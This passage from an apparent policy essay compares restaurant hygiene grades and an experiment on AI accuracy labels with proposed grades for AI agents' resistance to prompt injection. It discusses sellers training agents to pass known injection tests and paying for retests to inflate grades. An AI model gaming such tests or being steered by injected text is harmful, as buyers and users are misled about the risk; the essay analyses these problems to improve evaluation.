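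Full disclosure added about three right answers in every ten compared with no disclosure in the same market. Participants still handed over only 58% of decisions, even though they could see which system was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI regardless of the ratings. They tested full disclosure only in a market with nine poor systems, so the experiment can't show how much full disclosure would add to simple labels in a better market.

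### From the experiment to prompt injection

A test for prompt injection somewhat resembles the accuracy label, since a bad result reveals a weak agent but a good result leaves doubt. In the experiment, however, participants knew that a third of poor systems had high labels, and that share never changed. Sellers of agents can train their products to pass a known test. If they did so until two thirds of poor systems had high labels, and six out of ten systems were poor, somebody who followed the labels would be right 52.5% of the time, worse than the 55% expected from people working alone. Buyers would do better to ignore AI, even though the labels would look the same as before.

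Participants also found out immediately when an AI system had failed them, whereas the victim of an injection may never know. The systems in the experiment couldn't improve, because they had no real sellers and the payoffs were fixed. The results are therefore about how buyers choose, and can't show whether labels lead sellers to make better products. Erlei and colleagues warn that if the hidden flaw were poor safety or robustness, people might underestimate the risk even under full disclosure.

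### Grading a product that changes every month

A grade is useful only if the product stays much the same until the next inspection. Los Angeles inspectors visited about twice a year, and the New York evidence suggests that a restaurant can change too much between visits for its grade to remain useful. Agents change faster than restaurants, so an agent's grade should apply to one version and expire when the model changes. Frequent retesting is practical because testers can automate their attacks, whereas health inspectors have to visit each restaurant in person.

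Retesting an agent only when its model changes isn't enough, because new attacks appear between model updates and customers change the product too. An agent that deserves an A for summarising web pages may deserve a C once a customer connects it to the company's email and payroll.

Grading an agent's design would avoid some of these problems. The first level of Singapore's label covers features such as passwords and updates, which keep working when somebody invents a new attack. A similar grade for agents could depend on whether the agent asks a person before sending data to a new address, or whether it loses access to private files after reading a stranger's text. These limits can stay in place when the model changes. Such a grade would show buyers how much damage a successful attack could do, but not how often attacks succeed.

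It also matters who chooses the inspector. Los Angeles restaurants couldn't choose theirs, and audits of polluting plants in Gujarat became more honest once the plants could no longer choose their auditors. Some rankings of AI agents are already produced without a commission from any seller, although the companies that publish them sell services to developers or their customers. But the cluster of restaurant scores at exactly 90 shows that inspectors may be lenient even when the seller doesn't choose them, if a single point separates an A from a B.

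Grades with cut-offs can mislead even when the tester is honest. Suppose an agent gets an A if no more than 1% of 300 independent attacks succeed. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1.5% would still get an A about a third of the time. Los Angeles let restaurant owners pay for one extra inspection a year. If the seller of an agent could likewise pay for one retest and keep the better result, its chance of an A would rise to about 57%. Publishing the attack success rate and its margin of error beside the letter would make the grade less misleading, and the grade should count every test.

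Finally, buyers have to see the grade when they choose. Diners see the card as they enter, but a company may pick an agent months before an employee connects it to an inbox, and that connection often creates most of the risk. The screen where the employee grants access would be a good place for the grade, just as Yelp put its warning on the restaurant's page. Every agent should have to show a grade, even if it reads "not tested". Otherwise sellers could omit bad grades, and buyers might assume the agent hadn't been tested yet, as diners in Los Angeles apparently assumed about restaurants without a card.
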